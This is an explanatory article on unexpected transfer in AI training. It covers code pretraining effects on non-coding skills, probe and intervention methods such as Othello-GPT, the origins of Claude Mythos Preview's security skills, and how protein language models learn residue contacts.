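# Unexpected transfer: when specialised AI training teaches more than its domain

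## What counts as unexpected transfer, and how is it measured?

In machine learning, transfer is the effect that training on one task or domain has on a model's performance on another. It is positive if performance improves, negative if it worsens, and null if it doesn't change. A domain is a kind of data or task, such as Python code, protein sequences or records of a board game, and narrow training is training on data or rewards from a single domain. Developers often plan for transfer, as when they train a model on general text before adapting it to medical notes. Transfer is unexpected when nobody chose the training data to produce the ability that appeared. For example, some language models reason better about subjects unrelated to programming after training on source code. Models trained only on strings of amino acids carry information about how proteins fold, and a network trained only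 on lists of Othello moves keeps track of the discs on the board.

Research in psychology gives reasons to doubt that specialised training carries far beyond its domain. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that the improvement carried over only in part to other shapes. They concluded in 1901 that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share identical elements. That theory led to the later distinction between near and far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the example that studying algebra to improve in geometry is near transfer, while studying it to improve in Chinese is far transfer. Their pooled analysis of working-memory, video-game, music, chess and exercise-game training covered 21,968 people. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, and it fell to 0.00 once they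 corrected for publication bias and kept only studies whose control group did some other activity. Learning to program seems to transfer more. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2018), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, combined 105 studies and found a far-transfer effect of 0.47, though literacy and school achievement gained least and effects were smaller where the control group also received some teaching. Even near transfer can fail. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, report that only 1% of schoolchildren without market jobs could solve a market problem that more than a third of working children solved. These findings don't establish what neural networks can do, because networks learn by a different procedure, but they explain why researchers are suspicious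 of claims of far transfer and why the choice of control group matters so much.

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together with a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the intermediate values are called activations. The parameters start at random values and are learned through training, not written by hand. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its error as a single number called the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

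Most language models are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The same method works on other sequences, where a token might be an amino acid or a move in a game. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, so a model can learn things that the loss has no term for, such as grammar, protein folding or the rules of Othello. For example, a network that can work out the position on an Othello board will predict the next move better.

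Developers usually train large models in stages (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply the score, which developers then call a verifiable reward. Because RL works on the model's own attempts, the model must already succeed sometimes for training to have anything to reinforce.

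### Latent structure, spillover and general behaviour

Researchers have used the word transfer for three kinds of finding with quite different implications. In the first, a model learns latent structure, meaning facts that shape the training data without appearing in it. Examples are a protein's fold, when the model sees only the chain of amino acids, and the position on a game board, when it sees only the moves. The second is spillover, which is improvement on tasks outside the training domain, as when extra source code in the training data improves a model's answers to reasoning questions in English. The third is a change in general behaviour, which need not involve ability. For example, after a developer fine-tunes a model on one narrow task, the model may act differently in unrelated conversations, perhaps in its tone or honesty, while its test scores stay the same.

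A protein model that encodes folds is weaker evidence of generality than a code model that reasons better in English, because training rewards the protein model directly for encoding folds. A protein's fold restricts which amino acids can appear at each position, so a model that encodes the fold predicts them better. This is good evidence that prediction can push a network towards the causes behind its data, but it doesn't show that the network could do anything outside biology. English reasoning questions contribute nothing to the loss on a Python file, so if training on that file improves the model's answers to them, something it learned from code must be useful in a second domain.

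That inference assumes that the training data separates the domains cleanly, which it seldom does. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, point out that code files contain comments and other ordinary language, and that web text probably still contains some code after cleaning. They suspect that pairing code with descriptions of what it does may matter for the gains on other tasks. If so, part of what looks like spillover from code would be ordinary learning from English.

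The label "general-purpose" can obscure the same boundary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to two biological models, AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, because users can adapt such models to many tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. Those tasks all concern molecules, so a model may be versatile within biology and still show no spillover in the sense used here.

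### Training from scratch and training a broad model further

The model's starting point before the narrow training also matters. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so whatever it learns comes from its data and the design of the network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) relied on this in *Emergent World Representations* when they built Othello-GPT, a small language model for Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and it received no information about which squares are adjacent. Any representation of the board inside it must therefore have come from the game records. But this limited vocabulary also makes it impossible to test for spillover to English, because Othello-GPT has no tokens for English text.

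A large language model's pretraining data already includes mathematics, law, chess and code. If reinforcement learning on mathematics problems then raises the model's score on legal questions, the improvement could have several explanations. The model may have learned something new that legal reasoning also needs. The training may instead have brought out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. Or the model may only have become more likely to write out its steps, or learned to finish its answers in the expected format.

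For this reason, a result in one setting does not establish what would happen in the other. An untrained network can learn a representation of the board from Othello game records, but the same records might add nothing to a model that has already read thousands of games. Likewise, a broad model may get better at law after training on mathematics even if mathematics alone could not teach a network anything about law. Many experiments with code fall between these settings, because researchers train a model from scratch on a mixture of text and code and measure what the code adds.

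### Probes and interventions

Researchers have to look inside the network to find latent structure, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from the network's internal activations. They run the network on many inputs for which the fact is known, record the activations, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations. A non-linear probe has an extra layer and can recover facts that the network encodes in a more complex way, but a powerful probe may also compute the fact from information that the network merely passed along.

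An accurate probe therefore means little until we know how the same probe performs on an untrained network, and the standard control is a network of the same design with random weights. Probes on such a network usually beat chance, because even random weights preserve some information about the input. In the Othello study, a constant guess of "empty" gets about 47% of squares wrong, while non-linear probes got about 26% wrong on the randomised network and 1.7% at best on the trained one. The drop from 26% to 1.7% is the evidence of learning, since the drop from 47% to 26% occurs without training the network. Linear probes gave much weaker evidence, with errors above 20% on the trained network and between 27% and 29% on the randomised one.

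*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that comparisons of this sort should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found statistically significant "responses" because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. In the paper's equivalent for neural networks, a simple probe used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, with some accuracy, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, share this weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) warns that high automated interpretability scores for those features do not guarantee that the network has learned any complex computation.

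Even with randomised controls, a probe can detect information that the network encodes but does not use. To test for use, researchers alter the activations partway through the computation so that the probe reads a different fact, such as a black disc on a square instead of a white one. They then let the network finish and check whether its output fits the altered fact. When Li and colleagues did this to Othello-GPT, its predicted moves contained an average of 0.12 errors, judged against the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention.

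An intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe, though it does not always single out one explanation. Large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so disabling one may change nothing, and incompatible accounts of the network can fit the experiments equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some causal methods have produced plausible explanations even for random networks, so an intervention needs its own control.

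### Matched controls and the training budget

Researchers detect spillover and changes in general behaviour by comparing the outputs of different models. Ideally, one model is a matched control, with the same size, design, training procedure and amount of data as the other but without the narrow training. Released models rarely come in such pairs. Petty and colleagues give the example of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with further training on code, so a difference between the two combines the effect of code with the effect of more training. In another comparison that they criticise, the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model on about 26.5 billion. Scores also vary somewhat by chance between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

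Experimenters who mix code into text training data have to decide what to hold constant. In a fixed-budget design, the total amount of data stays the same, so every token of code displaces a token of text. In an added-data design, the amount of text stays the same, so adding code increases the total. If *m* is the share of code, a fixed budget of *N* tokens contains *mN* tokens of code and (1 − *m*)*N* of text. With *T* tokens of text held constant, the added-data total is *T*/(1 − *m*), so a mixture that is half code has twice as many tokens as the text alone.

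The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions. In the invented example below, four models of the same size take the same English test. Two were trained on data that was 20% code, and the other two on data with no code.

| Training data, in billions of tokens | Test score |
|---|---|
| 100 text | 60 |
| 80 text + 20 code | 58 |
| 100 text + 25 code | 62 |
| 125 text | 63 |

An experimenter with a fixed budget compares 58 with 60 and reports negative transfer, while one who adds data compares 62 with 60 and reports positive transfer. Both calculations are correct, but the fixed-budget loss includes the harm from removing 20 billion tokens of text, and the added-data gain includes any benefit from training on more data. Comparing against the model trained on 125 billion tokens of text helps separate these effects. The extra code was better than no extra data but slightly worse than the same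 amount of extra text. The fixed-budget result matters to a developer who can train on only 100 billion tokens, and the added-data result matters to one who has run out of good text but has spare code. If repeated runs of the text-only model scored anywhere from 57 to 63, all of these differences would be weak evidence of transfer.

Researchers can also express transfer as an amount of data. Effective data transferred is the extra target-domain data that a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one. Suppose a model pretrained on text reaches a certain loss on Python after training on 1 billion tokens of Python, and a model that starts with random weights needs 5 billion to reach the same loss. The effective data transferred is then 4 billion tokens.

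Petty and colleagues ran both designs, using models of about 374 million parameters and a base of 132 billion tokens of text. They raised the share of code up to 90% under the fixed budget and up to 50% with added data, and trained models on each mixture from five random seeds. For each added-data mixture, they also built a text-only dataset of the same total size, as in the bottom row of the table. Code improved some skills and harmed others under both designs.

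## Does training on code improve skills other than coding?

Training on code improves some skills unrelated to programming and harms others. The effect depends on how much code the data contains, when in training it appears and which skill researchers test.

An early version of the idea came in December 2022, when Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to trace the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, the family behind ChatGPT, to their training. According to Petty and colleagues, they speculated that code in the pretraining data was at least partly responsible for the improvement between two successive series of those models, particularly in complex reasoning, sensitivity to links between distant parts of a text, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The conjecture is plausible because a program often defines a variable in one place and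 uses it many lines later, and it works only if each step fits the ones before. But successive commercial models can differ in many ways, and their developers often keep the details private, so researchers had to train their own models to isolate the effect of code.

### The PanGu comparison

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared versions of PanGu, a family of Chinese language models, trained with and without code. Two existing versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, had been trained on text alone. The researchers trained a new 2.6-billion-parameter model, CodePanGu, from scratch on about 100 gigabytes of similar text plus 50 gigabytes of Python.

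CodePanGu beat the text model of the same size on all four tests of reasoning outside programming, though mostly by small margins. It scored 36.1% against the text model's 32.2% on analogies, 28.7% against 27.0% on questions from China's judicial examination, 46.1% against 45.9% on science questions, and 40.9% against 36.4% on a logic test. The logic scores match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 22, so that gain may come from a single question. CodePanGu also beat the 13-billion-parameter text model on all of these tests except logic.

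CodePanGu differed from the text-only PanGu in more than code. As mentioned earlier, it had far more training data. Petty and colleagues add that the two models had different numbers of attention heads (the parts of a network that relate tokens to one another) and slightly different optimiser settings. The models also split text into tokens differently, with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens for PanGu and 130,044 for CodePanGu. Another 50 gigabytes of Chinese text might have helped as much as the Python did, but Ma and colleagues had no model trained that way to compare.

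They also tested the link to chain-of-thought reasoning by putting worked reasoning into the models' input, which raised every score by more than 20 points. CodePanGu's lead grew from 0.1 to 1.5 points on science questions but shrank from 3.9 to 3.3 on analogies. These results give little support to the idea that training on code makes a model better at using such reasoning, and the experiment didn't test whether CodePanGu could produce better reasoning of its own.

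Ma and colleagues concluded that training on code caused almost no negative transfer, but their results include one large exception, a Chinese reading test in which the model must copy the answer from a passage. CodePanGu scored 8.7 for overlap with the correct answer, while the text model scored 15.3. CodePanGu also scored one to two points lower on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

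Adding code during fine-tuning had less consistent effects. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller text model on instructions that included code. It did slightly better on law and slightly worse on science and analogies than the same model fine-tuned on text instructions alone. They therefore recommended adding code during pretraining to improve general reasoning.

### How much code, and when?

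Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, ran a much larger set of experiments at the AI company Cohere. They trained 64 models, each with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters, and kept the total amount of data fixed when they varied the share of code. They reported most results as relative changes, so a 3% gain would raise a score of 50 to 51.5.

In one experiment, researchers trained six of their smaller models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up between 0% and 100% of the data. They averaged each model's scores on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language, including question answering and sentence completion. The model with 25% code scored highest, 3.4% above the model trained only on text. Scores held up until code reached 75% of the data, then fell sharply. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the text-only model.

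Factual knowledge, by contrast, declined as the share of code rose. On two sets of factual questions, the model trained on 25% code did 3.4% worse than the text-only model. The loss reached 31% at 75% code and 86% with no text. This is unsurprising because the training budget was fixed, so the added code replaced text that might have contained the answers.

The paper's larger gains came from training in two stages. One model was trained on 200 billion tokens of code and markup, then on 200 billion tokens of text with a little code mixed in. It was 8.8% better at reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Another model started with an even mix of code and text, followed by a similar text stage. It was 8.2% better than the text-only model at reasoning and about 4% better on factual knowledge. A model trained on the even mix throughout was only 3.2% better at reasoning and,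 judging from the paper's figures, about 15% worse on factual knowledge.

So a model can apparently benefit from early code and keep or recover its factual knowledge if mostly text follows. But the text-only model was trained in one long stage, so the comparison changes the schedule as well as the data. A text-only model trained in two stages would have shown how much the schedule contributed. The factual knowledge results for the model that began with code alone are also hard to interpret, because the paper's figures conflict. In one place, the model that began with the even mixture is 21% better than the one that began with code alone, but other figures imply a lead of only about 4%.

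Code also helped during cooldown, a short phase at the end of pretraining when developers lower the learning rate and give more weight to high-quality data. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one of their two-stage models on 40 billion more tokens in this phase. When 20% of this data was code, reasoning improved by 3.6% and factual knowledge by 10.1% compared with the model before cooldown. Without code, reasoning did not improve and factual knowledge rose by only 3.1%. Both versions received the same amount of extra data, so comparing them shows the effect of the data mixture more clearly than comparing either one with the model before cooldown.

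The kind of code mattered too. In models trained only on code, the team replaced 10% of the ordinary code with synthetic Python problems whose solutions had been formally verified (proved correct by a program). This improved reasoning in ordinary language by 9%. Replacing 15% with related material, such as discussions of programming and notebooks, improved it by 6.3%, but that material contains a good deal of English. In a model that later trained on text, the benefit of the synthetic problems shrank to about 2%.

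Aryabumi and colleagues also had another language model compare answers to 200 open-ended prompts unrelated to code. Models with code in their training data beat the text-only model 6.6 percentage points more often than they lost to it. The general pattern of results was similar at 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The team told VentureBeat that they expected the same in larger models, but cost kept them from testing it.

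### Which skills improve and which get worse

Averages over many tests can hide gains and losses that cancel out, so Petty and colleagues looked at individual tasks in the fixed-budget and added-data experiments from the previous section. They hypothesised that training on code could improve compositional generalisation, the ability to understand or produce new combinations of familiar parts. Programs constantly reuse the same variables and functions in new combinations, and a model might learn from this to do the same outside code.

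They fine-tuned their models on three tasks. Two of them, COGS and a version with simpler output called COGS-vf, require the model to translate English sentences into logical formulas. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula has to identify the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. Some test sentences use a familiar word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as a subject when it appeared only as an object in training. Harder ones put a familiar structure in a new place, with phrases like "on the mat" attached to subjects when they were attached only to objects in training. The third task, English Passivization, requires the model to turn active sentences into passive ones, so both input and output are ordinary English.

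Petty and colleagues also tested the models, without further training, on non-programming tasks from BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests. For each task, they fitted a straight line relating the score to the share of code in the training data. The table gives each line's slope as the predicted change in score, in percentage points, from no code to all code. The experiments stopped at 90% code under the fixed budget and 50% with added data, so the largest changes in the table go beyond what the researchers observed.

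| Task | Fixed budget | Added data |
|---|---|---|
| COGS-vf, new structures | +14.7 | +16.5 |
| COGS-vf, new roles for words | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| COGS, new structures | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| COGS, new roles for words | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| One-digit arithmetic | +6.2 | +17.2 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | +12.1 | +39.7 |
| English Passivization | −41.6 | −26.3 |
| Finding the shared meaning of word parts | −9.3 | −4.9 |
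| General knowledge | −8.4 | −9.7 |
| Reasoning about fantasy scenarios | −4.7 | −6.2 |
| Understanding implied answers | −1.3 | +0.6 |

The clearest gain was on new structures in COGS-vf. With added data, the accuracy estimated from the fitted lines was about 24% for a model trained on half code and about 15% for a text-only model trained on the same total number of tokens, so more data alone can't explain the difference. For familiar words in new roles, however, extra text helped almost exactly as much as extra code. Accuracy on new structures in the original COGS stayed near zero whatever the mixture.

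Petty and colleagues tested whether code helped with the formulas simply because both need matching brackets. They counted how often the brackets in the models' answers balanced, and found that training on code generally made little difference or slightly reduced the rate. They concluded that the models had become better at assigning the right role to each word. Balanced brackets are only a rough test of whether a formula is well formed, but the result is evidence against the bracket explanation.

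Arithmetic also improved, especially with longer numbers. Under the fixed budget, scores peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the data and tended to fall as the share rose further. The larger gains with added data are harder to attribute to code, because the published slopes for arithmetic do not include the text-only models trained on equal amounts of data. The questions were also multiple choice, and the possible answers to 68,824 times 42,716 included "banana" and "house", so a better score does not necessarily mean that the model can do the multiplication.

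The largest loss was on English Passivization. With added data, the fitted lines predict about 64% correct for a model trained on half code and 82% for the equivalent text-only model. Extra text also lowered scores on this task, so code accounts for only part of the decline. But the models in the added-data experiments had received as much text as the model trained without code, so removing text can't be the whole cause. Petty and colleagues suspect that a smaller share of ordinary language weakens the tendencies that help a model learn grammar.

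The paper illustrates harm with four BigBench tasks, on which scores mostly fell by less than 10 points across the whole range. Scores on one of them, judging whether an indirect reply means yes or no, barely changed and rose slightly with added data, although the paper lists it among the tasks that code harmed in both designs.

To test whether such differences could be due to chance, Petty and colleagues shuffled the code percentages within each task and fitted the lines again. They then pooled the real and shuffled slopes and split the pool at random 10,000 times to see how often differences as large as the observed ones appeared. For multiple-choice tasks under a fixed budget, code significantly increased the spread of the slopes and raised the upper quartile, the level that the best quarter of tasks exceeded. It did not significantly change the average. This test supports the claim that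 code produces strong gains on some tasks and makes results more uneven overall. It gives less support to their broader description of code as helpful on balance.

### Do the two experiments disagree?

Two studies report different effects of code on factual knowledge, mainly because they timed the code and text differently. Petty and colleagues shuffled the two together throughout training and found that factual knowledge declined. When Aryabumi and colleagues did the same, it fell in their models too. Their best recipe improved factual knowledge, with the gains coming when a stage of mostly text followed the mixed stage, and in cooldown.

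Some disagreement remains over language skills, partly because the studies tested different things. Aryabumi and colleagues averaged tests of comprehension and common sense, while Petty and colleagues focused on tasks that depend on grammar and word structure. A model could easily improve on one group of tests and decline on the other. Both experiments also used small models, and Petty and colleagues note that theirs could not show how code affects abilities that appear only in models with several billion parameters, such as following instructions well.

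Other research gives mixed results. Petty and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on code were better at entity tracking, which means following how things change in a text, such as what is in each of several boxes after someone moves the contents. This resembles following a variable's value through a program, so it is natural to expect transfer. Petty and colleagues also cite Mueller and colleagues (2024), who found that code helped models generalise in tasks that depend on syntax when the examples were in the prompt. That partly conflicts with the losses on English Passivization, which the models learned through fine-tuning.

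Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found no benefit from code on behavioural tasks from cognitive psychology. This is a reason not to treat code as a general aid to thinking, but the study has the same weakness as the entity-tracking one. Both compared models that other developers had already built, without matched controls. Longpre and colleagues (2024), whose study Petty and colleagues also discuss, removed code from the pretraining data and found that question answering got worse in several domains. They did not replace the code with text, so the models also had less data.

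### What is it about code that helps?

Code has regular syntax, exact meanings, meaningful names, explanatory comments and a fixed order of steps. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, altered these properties one at a time to find out which matter. They collected 120,000 programming instructions and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write solutions in ten programming languages. Then they made many versions of the data. In some, they removed all spaces, replaced variable names with labels such as "var_1", or attached comments to the wrong code. In others, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the programs as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), flowcharts, numbered instructions in English or code in an invented language.

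The researchers fine-tuned models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, in 3,331 experiments. They first compared four options, which were fine-tuning on the unaltered code, on 120,000 ordinary-language examples, on an equal mixture of the two, and no fine-tuning. Either the code or the mixture gave the best result on 64% of language and general-knowledge tasks and on 86% of tasks in mathematics and code understanding. If all four options were equally good, one of the two containing code would still come out best half the time, so the 64% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The code and language examples also came from different collections and covered different questions, so subject matter and quality may have contributed to the differences.

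The altered versions are more informative because they keep the same underlying problems. Nearly every alteration lowered scores compared with the original code. Structural changes did more harm than changes to names, keywords and comments, especially in mathematics and programming. Petty and colleagues suspect that descriptions alongside code are important for its wider benefits. If the pairing of code and comments were the main cause, mismatched comments should have done serious damage, but versions with misleading comments often remained competitive in these experiments.

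Models trained on pseudocode or flowcharts often matched or beat models trained on real, working code at tasks other than writing programs, even when the pseudocode and flowcharts used far fewer tokens. Models trained on numbered steps in plain English generally did worst, though the steps described the same procedures. Waheed and colleagues conclude that the models benefit from a compact, regular representation of a procedure, and that the exact syntax matters less.

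The finding about structure is hard to interpret because the structural changes include pseudocode and flowcharts, which often did no harm. The group's poor average must therefore come largely from other changes, such as removing spaces or turning the program into English prose. GPT-4o-mini may also have left out details or added explanations when it rewrote the programs.

The choice of programming language had smaller effects. Python often gave the best results on language tasks, perhaps because it looks more like English, while Java and Rust often ranked among the best for mathematics. Waheed and colleagues suggest that lower-level languages help with mathematical reasoning because they require programmers to specify more of what the computer does, but they did not test this explanation separately.

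All of these models had already been pretrained, so the experiments show which kinds of code work well as fine-tuning data, but not which properties of code matter when training a model from random weights. Much of the improvement could be elicitation of abilities the models already had.

The improvement in some skills may have a simpler explanation than better reasoning. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) considers why small models trained on a lot of code more readily produce tool calls, the structured messages a language model uses to make another program do something. A tool call consists largely of braces, colons and short names in quotation marks. These sequences are common in code and rare in prose, so a model trained mostly on prose initially gives them a low probability at every step. Code also contains many examples of matched brackets and paired quotation marks. On this account,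 the model learns a format that code and tool calls share, so the transfer is quite close even if the tool has nothing to do with programming.

### The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers of the largest models have also claimed that skills appeared without specific training. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it, largely because of its skill at finding software weaknesses and showing how attackers could use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable frontier model at the time. In a post that month, the company's security researchers wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained these skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks without help.

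If true, this would be spillover from general training to a specialised and dangerous skill. The transfer would not be very far, since much security work consists of reading and writing code. Coding was also only one of the three improvements that Anthropic named. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all, which is a stronger claim than saying that the skills were not explicitly trained. Ordinary programming data can include repairs to security flaws, so a model could get a good deal of relevant practice even if its developer never made security a goal.

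Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has conjectured instead that the skills come from direct training on security tasks. Such tasks would suit reinforcement learning because a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. This makes the conjecture plausible, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic trained the model this way.

A jump in security skills alone would suggest specialised training, while a jump across many subjects would fit Anthropic's account better. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. The estimated rate of progress was 1.86 times the earlier rate if the new trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it begins with Opus 4.6. Either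 figure suggests a broad improvement, but this is only indirect evidence for Anthropic's account, because the model could have improved broadly and received security training as well.

Sources describe the improvement in the model's security skills differently. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), calls the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks a "step-change" over earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and also found an improvement, though performance in the field was already rising rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says Anthropic's claims, if true, describe a massive leap, but it also reports sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on various security benchmarks.

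GPT-5.5's scores make it less likely that the improvement is peculiar to Anthropic, but they don't show its cause, because OpenAI's model might also have gained its skills from general training, security tasks or both. No public controlled comparison settles whether Anthropic's explanation or Millidge's is right. A direct test would need a second version of Mythos Preview, trained in the same way on the same amount of data, but with other programming work in place of any security tasks. If that version kept most of the skill, general training would be the better explanation. If it lost most of the skill, Millidge would probably be right.

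## How do protein models learn structure they were never shown?

The experiments on code mostly looked for spillover. Researchers can use protein models to test for latent structure, because developers train these models from scratch on sequences that contain no direct information about a protein's shape.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Biologists give each kind a letter, so they can write a protein as a string. Each unit in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which brings together residues that may be far apart in the string. Two residues are in contact if they end up close enough, usually within 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) counts a contact as long-range when the two residues are at least 24 positions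 apart in the string. Long-range contacts give the most information about the fold and are the hardest to predict.

A contact map is a square table with a row and a column for every residue. It has a 1 where two residues touch and a 0 elsewhere. To test a predicted map for a protein of *L* residues, researchers rank the pairs by score, take the top *L* or *L*/2, and report the precision, the share of those pairs that really touch. Random guesses have low precision because most pairs do not touch.

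### Why residues that touch tend to mutate together

Proteins that descend from a common ancestor usually keep a similar shape even as many of their residues change. Suppose a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one. If a mutation makes both positive, they repel each other and may destabilise the fold, but a second mutation can restore the attraction. Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022) explain in *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships* that residues in contact have to stay physically and chemically compatible, so the amino acids at the two positions become correlated through a process called coevolution.

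To find these correlations, biologists line up related sequences so that corresponding residues fall in the same column. The result is called a multiple sequence alignment. In the invented example below, each of 100 aligned sequences has either lysine (K, positively charged) or glutamate (E, negatively charged) at position 10, and likewise at position 50. At both positions, half the sequences have K and half have E.

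| Position 10 | Position 50 | Sequences | Expected if the positions were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | E | 45 | 25 |
| E | K | 45 | 25 |
| K | K | 5 | 25 |
| E | E | 5 | 25 |

Neither column looks unusual alone, but opposite charges occur together far more often than chance would produce. Mutual information measures the strength of the association. Sun (2019), in *Unsupervised and Supervised Structure Learning for Protein Contact Prediction*, gives the formula

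MI = Σ *f*(*a*, *b*) log [ *f*(*a*, *b*) / ( *f*(*a*) *f*(*b*) ) ]

where *f*(*a*, *b*) is the share of sequences with amino acid *a* in one column and *b* in the other, and *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) are the shares for each column separately. With logarithms to base 2, the example gives 0.53 bits. Independent columns would give 0, and columns that always had opposite charges would give 1.

A correlation does not prove that two residues touch. If position 10 touches position 50, and position 50 touches position 90, then positions 10 and 90 will also tend to vary together. A Potts model deals with this by fitting all the columns at once. It assigns every possible sequence *x* a probability

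*P*(*x*) = (1/*Z*) exp[ Σ *b*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ θᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) ]

Here *b*ᵢ describes which amino acids are common at position *i*, and θᵢⱼ is a table of couplings between the amino acids at positions *i* and *j*. If positions 10 and 90 vary together only because both are coupled to position 50, the model needs little or no direct coupling between them.

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, but computing it requires summing over every possible sequence, which is impractical. Many programs therefore maximise the pseudolikelihood, the probability of each residue given all the other residues in its sequence. They then reduce each coupling table to one number by squaring its entries, adding them up and taking the square root. The pairs with the largest numbers are the predicted contacts.

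Shared ancestry can also create false correlations, because closely related species inherit the same residues whether or not those residues touch. Lupo and colleagues generated artificial alignments from Potts models, with and without a realistic family tree. They treated the strongest couplings in the generating model as the "contacts" to predict, so the test did not use measured contacts. Adding the tree reduced a newly fitted Potts model's accuracy at predicting these contacts two to three times as much as it reduced the accuracy of MSA Transformer, a language model that reads whole alignments.

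### From hidden residues to a contact map

Researchers fit a separate Potts model to each protein family, whereas a single protein language model covers many families. Meta's ESM models learn by masked prediction. Training hides some residues in a sequence, and the network assigns probabilities to the amino acids that could fill each gap. Each input is a single sequence, with no alignment.

This task rewards a network for finding coevolving pairs, as in the example above. Without position 50, the best a network can do is give K and E equal probability at position 10, for a loss of 0.69. If it uses position 50, it can give the right letter a probability of 0.9 in 90% of sequences, and the average loss falls to about 0.33. The reduction equals the mutual information between the two positions, measured with natural logarithms. Masked prediction is also similar to the pseudolikelihood method,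 since both predict residues from the rest of the sequence.

In 2019, Rives and colleagues, who developed the first ESM models, found that a linear projection trained on known structures could recover contacts from a network's internal representations. *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020) then showed that very little training on structures was needed. It used attention maps, which record how much the network draws on each position when it updates its representation of another. ESM-1b, with 650 million parameters, has 660 attention heads, each producing its own map.

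Rao and colleagues first made each map symmetrical, because contacts have no direction. They then subtracted the background score that each pair would get just because its two positions score highly with many others. A logistic regression combined the 660 scores for each pair into a probability of contact. They trained this regression, a kind of linear probe, on just 20 proteins with known structures and left the language model unchanged. The regression showed that 102 of the heads were useful for predicting contacts.

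They tested the method on 14,842 other proteins and compared it with Gremlin, a program that fits Potts models. The table gives precision for the top *L* long-range predictions.

| Model | Precision |
|---|---|
| ESM-1, 6 layers | 13.2% |
| ESM-1, 12 layers | 23.7% |
| ESM-1, 34 layers | 34.7% |
| ESM-1b, 33 layers | 41.1% |
| Gremlin, with alignments from ESM's training data | 31.3% |
| Gremlin, with larger alignments | 39.3% |

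ESM-1b clearly beat Gremlin when both had access to the same sequences. When Gremlin used the larger alignments, ESM-1b's lead was small, and it did better on only 55% of proteins.

The regression cannot have supplied most of this information, because the same regression reached only 13.2% precision on the smallest network. When Rao and colleagues trained the regression on just one protein, average precision was 35.6%, though it varied a lot with the choice of protein. They also trained it without any known structures, to match Gremlin's strongest couplings for 20 proteins. Precision was then 39.9%, almost as high as with real structures.

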